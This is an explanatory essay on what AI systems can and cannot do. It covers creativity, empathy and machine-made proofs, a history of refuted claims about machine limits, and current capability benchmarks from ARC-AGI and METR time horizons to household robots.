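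Turing's point about learning is stronger than his point about surprise, because a machine can also surprise people by breaking down. Nobody at OpenAI could have ordered a computer, step by step, to disprove Erdős's conjecture, since nobody knew the steps. People did order it in a looser sense, by choosing how to train the model and which problem to give it. In that sense, people often order students to make their discoveries too, since universities choose how to train them and supervisors often choose their problems.

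Researchers can test creativity by asking people to judge ideas without knowing where they came from. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked people and chatbots to think of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a rope and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, but the best human ideas were at least as good. This is a very limited test of creativity, and the chatbots were much weaker than today's. Still, the results are not what we would expect if machines entirely lacked an ability that people have.

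Someone could object that creative work has to express something. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. By this standard, a machine without feelings can't be creative, however good its sonnets are. But people don't usually apply this standard to each other. If a happily married songwriter writes a convincing song about divorce, we still consider it creative. Whether the writer had the feelings matters more if a reader wants to know how a particular widow felt. They can't learn that from a poem by a machine, or from one by a human poet who never met her.

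### Empathy

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) recalls asking Bengio at a 2023 conference how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She objects partly to the word "superhuman", which she thinks hides what people value about being human. That may be a good reason to choose another word, but her list of what the system lacks combines abilities with experiences, and empathy involves both.

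Psychologists usually distinguish working out what someone feels from sharing the feeling, and both from caring about the person. A machine can work out what people feel if it draws the right conclusions from what they say and how they look, and it can respond in a way that helps. If it isn't conscious, it can't share the feeling. Whether it can care depends on what caring is. A machine that notices when a patient is frightened, stays with her and changes its plans for her sake does much of what a caring nurse does, but it may not feel any concern for the patient.

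In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took patients' questions that doctors had answered on an online forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals, who weren't told which answers were which, rated the chatbot's as more empathetic. The comparison was rather unfair to the doctors, who were answering strangers in their spare time and wrote much less. The ratings also measured only how empathetic the answers seemed, so they don't show whether ChatGPT or the doctors felt any empathy.

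A 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak separately tested how a reply's words and its supposed source affect whether people feel heard. People described a situation they were dealing with and then read a reply. AI-written replies made them feel more heard than replies written by other people, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. So the AI was good at finding the right words, but people also wanted the words to come from a person.

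Better technology can't supply that part honestly. A machine could get the full effect by pretending to be human, but then people would only believe they were getting what they wanted. The effect might also shrink as people get used to talking to machines. If it does, it was a preference about who should show empathy rather than a permanent part of what empathy is.

### Does a proof have to help people understand?

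In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede apply a constitutive requirement to mathematical proof, an activity that seems much less personal. They argue that proofs have historically been intelligible and shareable. A good proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, discuss and use elsewhere. It also gives them a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle check the proof themselves. According to the article's introduction, this is a "radical new definition" of proof, and the AI proofs don't meet it.

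Under the formal definition of proof that Nesterov credits to Hilbert, the Lean code counts as a proof whether or not anyone understands it. Both sides can agree that the Riemann hypothesis is true, that computers have checked the code and that nobody yet understands it. They disagree about whether to call the code a proof because they define "proof" differently.

De Toffoli and Duede have a strong case that mathematicians want more than correctness. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who measured mathematicians' success by whether they help people think more clearly, not by how many theorems they produce. Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. People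 can learn a great deal from a proof with a small, repairable mistake, and may learn nothing from a correct one.

More than a year before the Riemann proof, *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) proposed that every proof must have a form people can understand, so this requirement wasn't invented to deny Claude credit. Mathematicians have also been reluctant to accept unintelligible work by humans. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki released about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Most experts couldn't follow them, and in 2018 two who had studied them closely reported a serious gap. But people doubted that Mochizuki's argument was correct, whereas the Lean and Mathlib organisations have "full confidence" in the Riemann proof.

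Being able to check a proof is also different from understanding it. Reading the 17 million lines of Lean code at ten seconds a line, eight hours every day, would take about sixteen years. Someone who did this and found each step valid would no longer be relying on a computer to check the proof, but she might still have no idea why the theorem is true. Many mathematicians already rely on long human proofs they haven't read, and the Riemann proof is a more extreme case of this.

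If understanding is added to the definition of a task, people can use similar additions to dismiss anything a machine does. When a machine does something they said no machine would ever do, they can say that the task also requires something else. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true and why. The machine helped to answer the first question, and it would be misleading to call this empty because the second remains. Yates goes too far in the other direction by saying that AI has overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours", if explaining the result to people is part of the endeavour.

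One way to avoid the danger is to treat the missing part as a separate task. Machines can try to explain a proof, and mathematicians can judge the explanation by whether they can use its ideas on new problems. An essay in Boston Review mentions an account on which mathematical understanding consists of certain abilities to reason successfully. If that account is right, a machine could also have that understanding.

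If AI eventually rewrites the Riemann proof so that number theorists can read and teach it, the proof will meet De Toffoli and Duede's requirement, which concerns what readers get from a proof, regardless of who wrote it. De Toffoli and Duede also mention the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines from June 2026 that asks mathematicians to "affirm the humanity of authorship". Read strictly, this would mean that no machine could be the author of a proof, however clearly it wrote. Mathematicians may have good reasons for such a rule, such as wanting a person to answer for mistakes, but the rule would deny machines the status of author without showing that there is anything they can't do.

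## How have earlier claims about what machines cannot do fared?

A critic who says that no machine will ever do something can add a new requirement once a machine does it, but this is harder when the original claim is in print. The claims below come from people who knew the field, and each is specific enough to compare with what happened. They are famous, so they are not a representative sample of claims about machines. For each one, it matters whether the author meant that no machine could ever do the thing or only that none could do it yet, because people often confuse the two when they retell a claim.

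### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed *perceptrons*, early neural networks that learned to recognise patterns. A perceptron makes many small tests of its input, multiplies each result by a weight, adds the products and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights.

The best-known limit of such machines concerns *exclusive-or*, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A staircase light with two switches can work this way, so that it is on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose a perceptron has a single layer of weights, w₁ for the input x₁ and w₂ for the input x₂, and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. To compute exclusive-or, it must meet four conditions:

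- For inputs 0 and 0 it must output 0, so θ ≥ 0.
- For inputs 1 and 0 it must output 1, so w₁ > θ.
- For inputs 0 and 1 it must output 1, so w₂ > θ.
- For inputs 1 and 1 it must output 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

But if w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ, and θ is not negative, then their sum is also greater than θ. No weights meet all four conditions, so no amount of training will find any that do.

Adding one hidden layer removes the limit. One hidden unit can switch on when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which means at least one input is 1, and another when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which means both are. The output unit subtracts the second unit's value from the first's and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5, which gives the right answer in all four cases.

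In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) used similar reasoning to prove that a perceptron cannot tell whether a drawing is in one piece if each of its tests covers only a small patch. One example is a drawing of three long parallel bars. A short link at the left end joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar, and another link at the right end does the same. The drawing is in one piece only if the two links go to different bars.

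When both links go to the top bar, the perceptron should answer no. Moving only the left link to the bottom bar should change the answer to yes, so it must raise the total above the threshold. Moving only the right link must do the same. No test covers both ends, so moving both links raises the total by the sum of the two increases, and the perceptron answers yes. But the correct answer is no, because the top bar is now on its own.

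### How a theorem about one design became a verdict

These proofs are correct, but they apply only to perceptrons whose tests are restricted. Minsky and Papert noted that without such restrictions, a perceptron could in principle compute any yes-or-no function of this kind, although it might need an astronomical number of tests. They also listed a type in which each test is itself a small perceptron, which makes the whole machine a network with one hidden layer that can compute exclusive-or.

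They also made a broader judgement, which they did not prove. They reported that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines, with generally disappointing results. The machines did well on very simple problems but quickly got worse as the problems got harder, and making them bigger didn't usually help much. The last chapter gives their "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to many layers would be sterile, and describes explaining or rejecting this judgement as an important research problem.

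Many people remembered the judgement as if it were part of the theorem. According to the lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, other researchers' interpretation of the book led them to almost completely abandon neural networks for over a decade. The book wasn't the only cause. Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who studied the controversy, argues that the rise of a rival school, which built AI out of symbols and rules, produced the official reading that researchers had to give up neural networks. Researchers closer to the subject read the results more flexibly.

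Papert later retold the rivalry as a fairy tale. In Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, a jealous "artificial" sister wants to keep Lord DARPA and his money for herself (DARPA is the Pentagon's research agency). She sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her "natural" sister with a book.

The pessimism had a real basis, because Rosenblatt's learning rule worked for only one layer of weights and few people knew a good way to train hidden layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, which others had discovered earlier. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the final error, and adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. Their network learned exclusive-or, one of the first problems they tried.

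So people had mixed up a proven limit on one design with a practical problem in training another, and together these looked like a barrier for neural networks in general. Designs to which the theorem didn't apply were known from the start. There was no widely known way to train them, but nobody had proved that it couldn't be done.

### What Dreyfus wrote about chess

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Hubert Dreyfus (1965) wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He was describing the programs of 1965, though he is often said to have claimed that computers would never play chess. Within about two years, he lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Papert (1968) recalls in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that he arranged the game. When a newsletter printed the moves next to the sentence about amateur chess, Dreyfus complained that he had reported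 a fact and made no prediction.

He repeated this defence on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer on 12 May 1997, the day after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He said he had recognised from the beginning that chess was a formal game, which computers could in principle play at world-champion level.

The 1965 paper only partly supports Dreyfus. It treats chess as calculable in principle, but it also puts chess and Go in an area of intelligent activity that digital computers could handle "to only a small extent". Dreyfus argued that whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, which in turn depends on which pieces are in danger, so a program would either use crude definitions and play badly or get stuck in a loop. He thought digital computers were near their limit, and that significant progress would have to wait for a completely different kind of computer.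 He never said that chess was impossible for machines, but his prediction about digital computers was wrong, since Deep Blue and the machines that ran AlphaGo were digital computers.

Papert thought the underlying mistake was to treat one algorithm's failure as a sign that the problem was unsolvable. A year later, many readers of *Perceptrons* began making the same mistake about neural networks.

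People who had no objection to machine intelligence also underestimated chess programs. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admits that he told an AI class the year before that computers would not challenge the best players for many years. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the 1997 match, but he scored two and a half.

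### Pronouns

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a test of common sense based on pairs of sentences. In one pair, town councillors refuse to give angry demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Here "they" means the councillors, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. A program sees one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and has to say what the pronoun refers to. Guessing gets about 50 percent right, and people get nearly all of them right.

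Levesque and colleagues said a large collection of English text would probably not help much. They called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the two words could reveal the answer to the question about the councillors. Their claim covered only this method and had no time limit.

The claim seemed right at first. The challenge's official page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, gives 58 percent as the best score in the 2016 contest, too low for a prize. But language models later succeeded using the method that was not supposed to work. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report that models trained on large amounts of text and then on similar problems reached 72.5 percent on a standard set in May 2019 and 90.1 percent that November.

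Isaak and Michael report that Levesque had also thought anything able to answer such questions was probably thinking in the full sense. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's designers, no longer accept this. They conclude that the test was easy to mark but didn't measure common sense, and that they had wrongly assumed machines would need the same knowledge as people to answer its questions.

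Others had raised the objection before any program succeeded, so it doesn't amount to moving the goalposts. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, thought a smart graduate student could probably crack the test, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first program to score far above chance.

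### Bears and sums

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence. The octopus can't help because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

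Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that any pure language model would. In May 2020, before they presented their paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, a larger model that also learned only by predicting text. After seeing some worked examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right. Today's chatbots can also give sensible advice about bears.

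The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment had read only two people's messages, whereas a language model has read countless accounts of bears, sticks and people in danger, so the examples failed as predictions of what models could learn to do. The general argument survives because Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker uses them to convey, which is often about something outside language. A system might give perfect advice without grasping that relation. But the more the argument relies on this definition, the less it implies about what the system can do. Most leading chatbots have also learned from pictures and from people's ratings of their answers, so their success doesn't directly test a claim about systems trained only on text.

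### Claims that still stand

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every statement in the predicate calculus, the standard language of logic, whether it follows from the rules of logic alone. The mathematical results of 2026 don't affect this proof, because proving many hard theorems is different from having a method that always works. Papert mentioned this limit in his reply to Dreyfus and added that it applies to humans too.

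A claim Dreyfus made in 1997 has also held up. On The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, the philosopher Daniel Dennett accused him of moving the goalposts and challenged him to name something that Cog, a humanlike robot at MIT, would never do. Dreyfus answered that Cog would never understand natural language if its programmers built it out of symbols and rules, but that a computer simulating the brain's neurons might well be intelligent. Nearly thirty years later, the machines that handle language well are neural networks, and nobody has matched them with hand-written rules.

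This was more cautious than his 1965 position that digital computers could not handle translation or other everyday uses of language at all. He turned out to be right about one way of programming computers, but wrong to extend the claim to computers in general.

### Dates that passed

Optimists have a poor record too. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would prove an important new theorem, and most theories in psychology would be written as computer programs. The chess prediction came true thirty years late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but most theories in psychology are still not written as programs.

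In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985, machines still could not clean a hotel room or answer a customer's letter.

Dreyfus collected other predictions that had not come true on time. In 1957 Erwin Reifler expected that in about two years a device would be able to read a whole printed page at a glance, and in 1960 Herbert Gelernter expected machines to prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. People also overrated what machines had already done. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof about isosceles triangles that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus of Alexandria had published the proof in about AD 300.

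Later forecasters made similar mistakes. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists and were training more.

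By 1960, the linguist and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had explained one cause of such mistakes. Researchers in machine translation had quickly solved many problems and thought a working system was close, but they had solved the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. A missed date is therefore good evidence that someone misjudged the remaining difficulty but weak evidence that the task is impossible, as the chess prediction shows.

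### How much can the record support?

Several of the failed claims share the same kind of reasoning. Someone understood why a familiar method couldn't do a task, couldn't think of a better method, and concluded that the task was out of reach for a much wider class of machines. Their failure is a good reason to be sceptical of similar arguments about tasks that machines still can't do. The theorems have all held, but each applies only to the machines and tasks its assumptions cover.

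The failure of these earlier claims doesn't prove that machines will acquire the remaining abilities. Chess, addition and pronoun puzzles have definite right answers, so progress on them is easy to measure, and engineers may simply have solved the easier problems first. Dreyfus joked that by some AI researchers' standards, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. But people often call a task easy only after a machine has done it. In 1965 Dreyfus thought everyday language was further out of reach than chess, and few people then would have called it an easy problem.

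The record of such claims is also biased toward refutations. A single machine can refute a claim that no machine will ever do something, but without a proof, no number of failed attempts can confirm it. Suppose critics make a hundred such claims, eighty of which are true, and machines eventually refute the other twenty. A historian who counts only the settled cases will find twenty failures and no successes, even though the critics were right four times out of five. People also tend to remember the refuted claims, because they make better stories than claims that still stand.

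The bias is reversed for forecasts with dates. Simon's forecast failed publicly in 1985, and it would count as a failure even if machines had learned to do all human work a year later. A long list of failures on both sides therefore doesn't show how likely machines are ever to do the things they still can't.

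## Which human abilities do machines still lack?

A claim that machines can't yet do something is easier to check than a claim that they never will, but it also goes out of date quickly. Bengio has made several lists of what machines lack, and they have changed a lot.

In a 2019 talk in Montreal, covered in Synced's *Yoshua Bengio on Human vs Machine Intelligence*, Bengio argued that bigger datasets, bigger models and faster chips would not be enough. Machines needed far more examples than people to learn a new task, and they struggled in conditions unlike those they had trained on. They also lacked common sense, were poor at discovering causes, and tended to forget old skills when they learned new ones.

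By 2025 Bengio's list was much shorter. In his talk on catastrophic risks that year, he said new reasoning models had overcome obstacles that he and others had expected to last many more years. He saw the biggest remaining gap in planning, especially over long periods, and another in control of a body. On the London panel that November, he mentioned spatial and robotic abilities.

According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), Bengio said in February 2026 that AI would be extremely weak in some ways while being dangerous in the wrong hands, which makes the idea of a single moment when machines reach human level meaningless. If he is right, we have to look at each ability separately.

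### Learning from a few examples

In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI, of how well machines learn new rules. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. For example, the inside of every closed shape might turn yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People usually need only two or three examples.

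GPT-3 solved none of these puzzles in 2020, but OpenAI's o3 solved 76 percent in December 2024. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version in March 2025, and the best systems at the time solved less than 5 percent of it. Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved 85 percent of the harder version, while the people who had tried that version averaged 60 percent.

The third version, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal themselves. People could finish all the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1 percent when the test came out. The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people, so a system that finishes a level may still get little credit. Developers have since released much stronger models, and scores on the first two versions rose quickly, so this result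 may soon be out of date.

Bengio had used the same example in *Yoshua Bengio*, a short essay on what neural networks were missing. He wrote that a person learns a new video game very quickly, but a network needs a huge amount of play. Language models also need far more text than people do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, while a 13-year-old has typically heard fewer than 100 million words. However, a model has to learn a language only once, and it can then pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. Its slow initial learning matters most in fields such as robotics, where there isn't a comparable amount of data.

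### Ten areas of ability

A month before the London panel, Bengio and more than thirty co-authors published a much more detailed inventory (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025). *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as wide-ranging and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It uses ten areas of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on mental tests.

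Each area is worth 10 percent of the total score, divided among narrower abilities. The 10 percent for on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, is split into 4 for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule. A system counts as AGI if it scores 100 percent, which requires full marks in every area.

| Area (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
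|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the goals of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
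| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a picture | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total depends on debatable choices. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could get nine of the ten points for speed even if it retained nothing between sessions, and doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the designers use their discretion in choosing the weights, adapting human tests to machines, and combining the scores.

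The overall score depends heavily on how the ten scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues add them, which is equivalent to averaging them. If they had multiplied the scores and taken the tenth root instead, GPT-5 would have got zero, because one of its scores is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a rival measure that gives less credit for uneven scores. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total could mislead people, and recommend publishing all ten scores.

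*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 scores in November 2026, although they describe models that developers have since replaced. It also notes that the ten areas omit six physical or sensory abilities on the psychologists' list. A machine could therefore score 100 percent and still be unable to tie a shoelace, in which case Bengio's claim on the panel would not have come true.

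### Learning on the job

GPT-5 got no points for long-term memory storage because a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can use anything in the text it is currently processing, but its weights keep nothing from that text afterward. Developers partly get around this by giving models very long texts to work from, or by having them save notes and look them up later.

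Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long texts take a lot of computation to process and don't scale to tasks that depend on days or weeks of experience. Notes are still useful, as diaries and filing cabinets are for people, but they work much better for facts than for skills. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the problem to saxophone lessons in which no pupil ever learns to play, because each is sent away after one mistake and the next is given written instructions about what went wrong.

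People can lose the ability to remember new events and still learn new skills. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could hold a conversation but soon forgot that it had happened. He still got better at tracing a star while looking at it in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. An AI model that keeps notes has roughly the opposite problem. It can look up what happened yesterday, but it hasn't become more skilled from yesterday's practice.

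One possible remedy is to keep adjusting some of the weights during use. In a 2025 experiment at MIT, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. It then answered about 47 percent of questions correctly without the passage, up from about 33 percent. But as it trained on more passages in turn, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones, which is the forgetting that Bengio listed in 2019.

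Even so, the difficulty of learning continually looks like a practical gap. Brains learn new things without losing most of the old ones, and developers can already add knowledge to a model by retraining it on old and new data together. They need a cheaper way to do this every day for each user or workplace. According to Rediff, Demis Hassabis said in February 2026 that AI systems still needed the ability to learn on their own, among other things, before AGI, which he expected in five to eight years.

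### How long a task can a machine finish?

Bengio thought METR's measurements tracked the most important remaining gap, planning over long periods. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR runs each model on over a hundred software tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

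Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and s determines how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR results in which GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about 5.9 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 66 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later, had horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes. The length of task that models finish half the time had doubled, while the length they finish 80 percent of the time had barely changed.

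Many jobs require more than 80 percent reliability. If the curve for Opus 4.6 also held at higher levels of reliability, the model would reach 95 percent only on tasks that take a person up to about five minutes. People make mistakes too, but they often notice them and ask for help.

These estimates are also very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, partly because the tests contained too few hard tasks. METR (2026) said in January that it was working to raise this ceiling on task difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

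Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks requiring judgement than on coding. The update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

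Real work may also be harder than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of AI time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He reports that at 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates were extrapolated from another index, not measured directly by METR, so this doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do a day and a half of ordinary office work.

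### Paid projects

A more direct test is to give AI agents work that somebody has already paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this with 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields including animation, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did.

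Trained evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does and a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators judge the work as a whole because a design can satisfy every item on a checklist and still look amateurish. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent's automation rate was 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a rate of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model, compared with about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is very rapid progress on work that involves many kinds of files and often depends on visual judgement.

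Fable 5.2 still fails most of the projects, but the remaining gap may be smaller than it looks. The standard is the freelancers' own work, which passes by definition, and a second freelancer given the same brief would probably fall short on some projects too. But Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with people, physical work, or a long wait to judge the result, so the 41.3 percent isn't a share of all jobs, or even of all remote work.

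Employees also have to work out requirements that their instructions leave out. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead its own index of AI capabilities.

### Choosing and judging experiments

Research is a useful test of planning because nobody knows the answer in advance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. A model or a human expert decided what to try, and the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code in every case. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best expert attempt set the standard for that task.

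The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a result, a model this efficient would need about 17. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

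Experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance.

Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas, and none contained a major component that didn't already exist in the literature. None of the experts' submissions contained one either, so the tasks didn't reveal a difference between people and machines in the ability to invent.

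The models had a clear score to aim for, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two older models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

Anthropic's TASTE test comes closer to this. It contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the preferred answer about 77 percent of the time. The best model in the original tests, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent, while guessing would score 50. Experts can be wrong, but the result fits other evidence of weak judgement. In June, METR (2026) saw Claude Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task, even though it solved software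 tasks that no earlier public model had solved.

These weaknesses may have a common cause. Developers train models by trial and error, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. METR (2026) saw a similar pattern in Claude Mythos 5.2, calling the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but doubting that it could fully automate AI research. Judgement is harder to train because good feedback is lacking, but people also have to learn it from slow and unreliable feedback.

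### Robots in laboratories and homes

Machines can do some spatial tasks well. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles on public roads without a driver. According to the company's analysis, they had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. But driving involves simple controls and avoiding contact with objects, whereas a household robot has to touch them constantly.

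In January 2024, researchers at Stanford described Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels that learned each task from a few dozen demonstrations. In controlled trials, it wiped up spilled wine on 95 percent of attempts but cooked and served a shrimp on only 40 percent. Longer tasks are harder partly because errors accumulate. A robot that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete twenty steps in a row about 36 percent of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes.

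In 2025, Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford ran a contest in which programs attempted fifty household tasks in a simulator. The organisers provided 10,000 demonstrations, but the winning program scored 26 percent, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. The robots were simulated, so worn or faulty hardware can't explain the result.

Ordinary homes add clutter, pets and furniture that a robot has never seen. An earlier robot from Physical Intelligence had tidied unfamiliar homes. In November 2025 the company reported that it had trained a newer model on the robot's own practice as well as on demonstrations. This training more than doubled how many times an hour the robot could complete some of its hardest tasks, and roughly halved its failures. The robot could make espresso for a whole day and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for two hours.

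A product on the market may do less by itself than its advertising suggests. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. When the journalist Joanna Stern tried it for The Wall Street Journal, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. The robot took just over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a fridge and five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher.

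Remote control also helps identify what limits a robot. Mobile ALOHA could cook a three-course meal when a person steered its arms, so its body was good enough and its program was the main limit. Neo was slow even when a person controlled it, which suggests its body or controls were limiting it too.

Experts disagree about which problem matters most. The roboticist Ken Goldberg emphasises the shortage of data. He estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and there is far less data on robots handling objects. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks touch matters more. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and he argues that robots won't learn dexterity just by watching videos of people, because videos don't record what the hands feel. Physical Intelligence's results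 suggest that better methods also help.

All three could be right, since a robot needs data, good hands and a way to learn from practice. None has identified a reason why an artefact couldn't have these things. The evidence supports Bengio's claim on the panel that machines are further behind in physical work than in most work at a computer.

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

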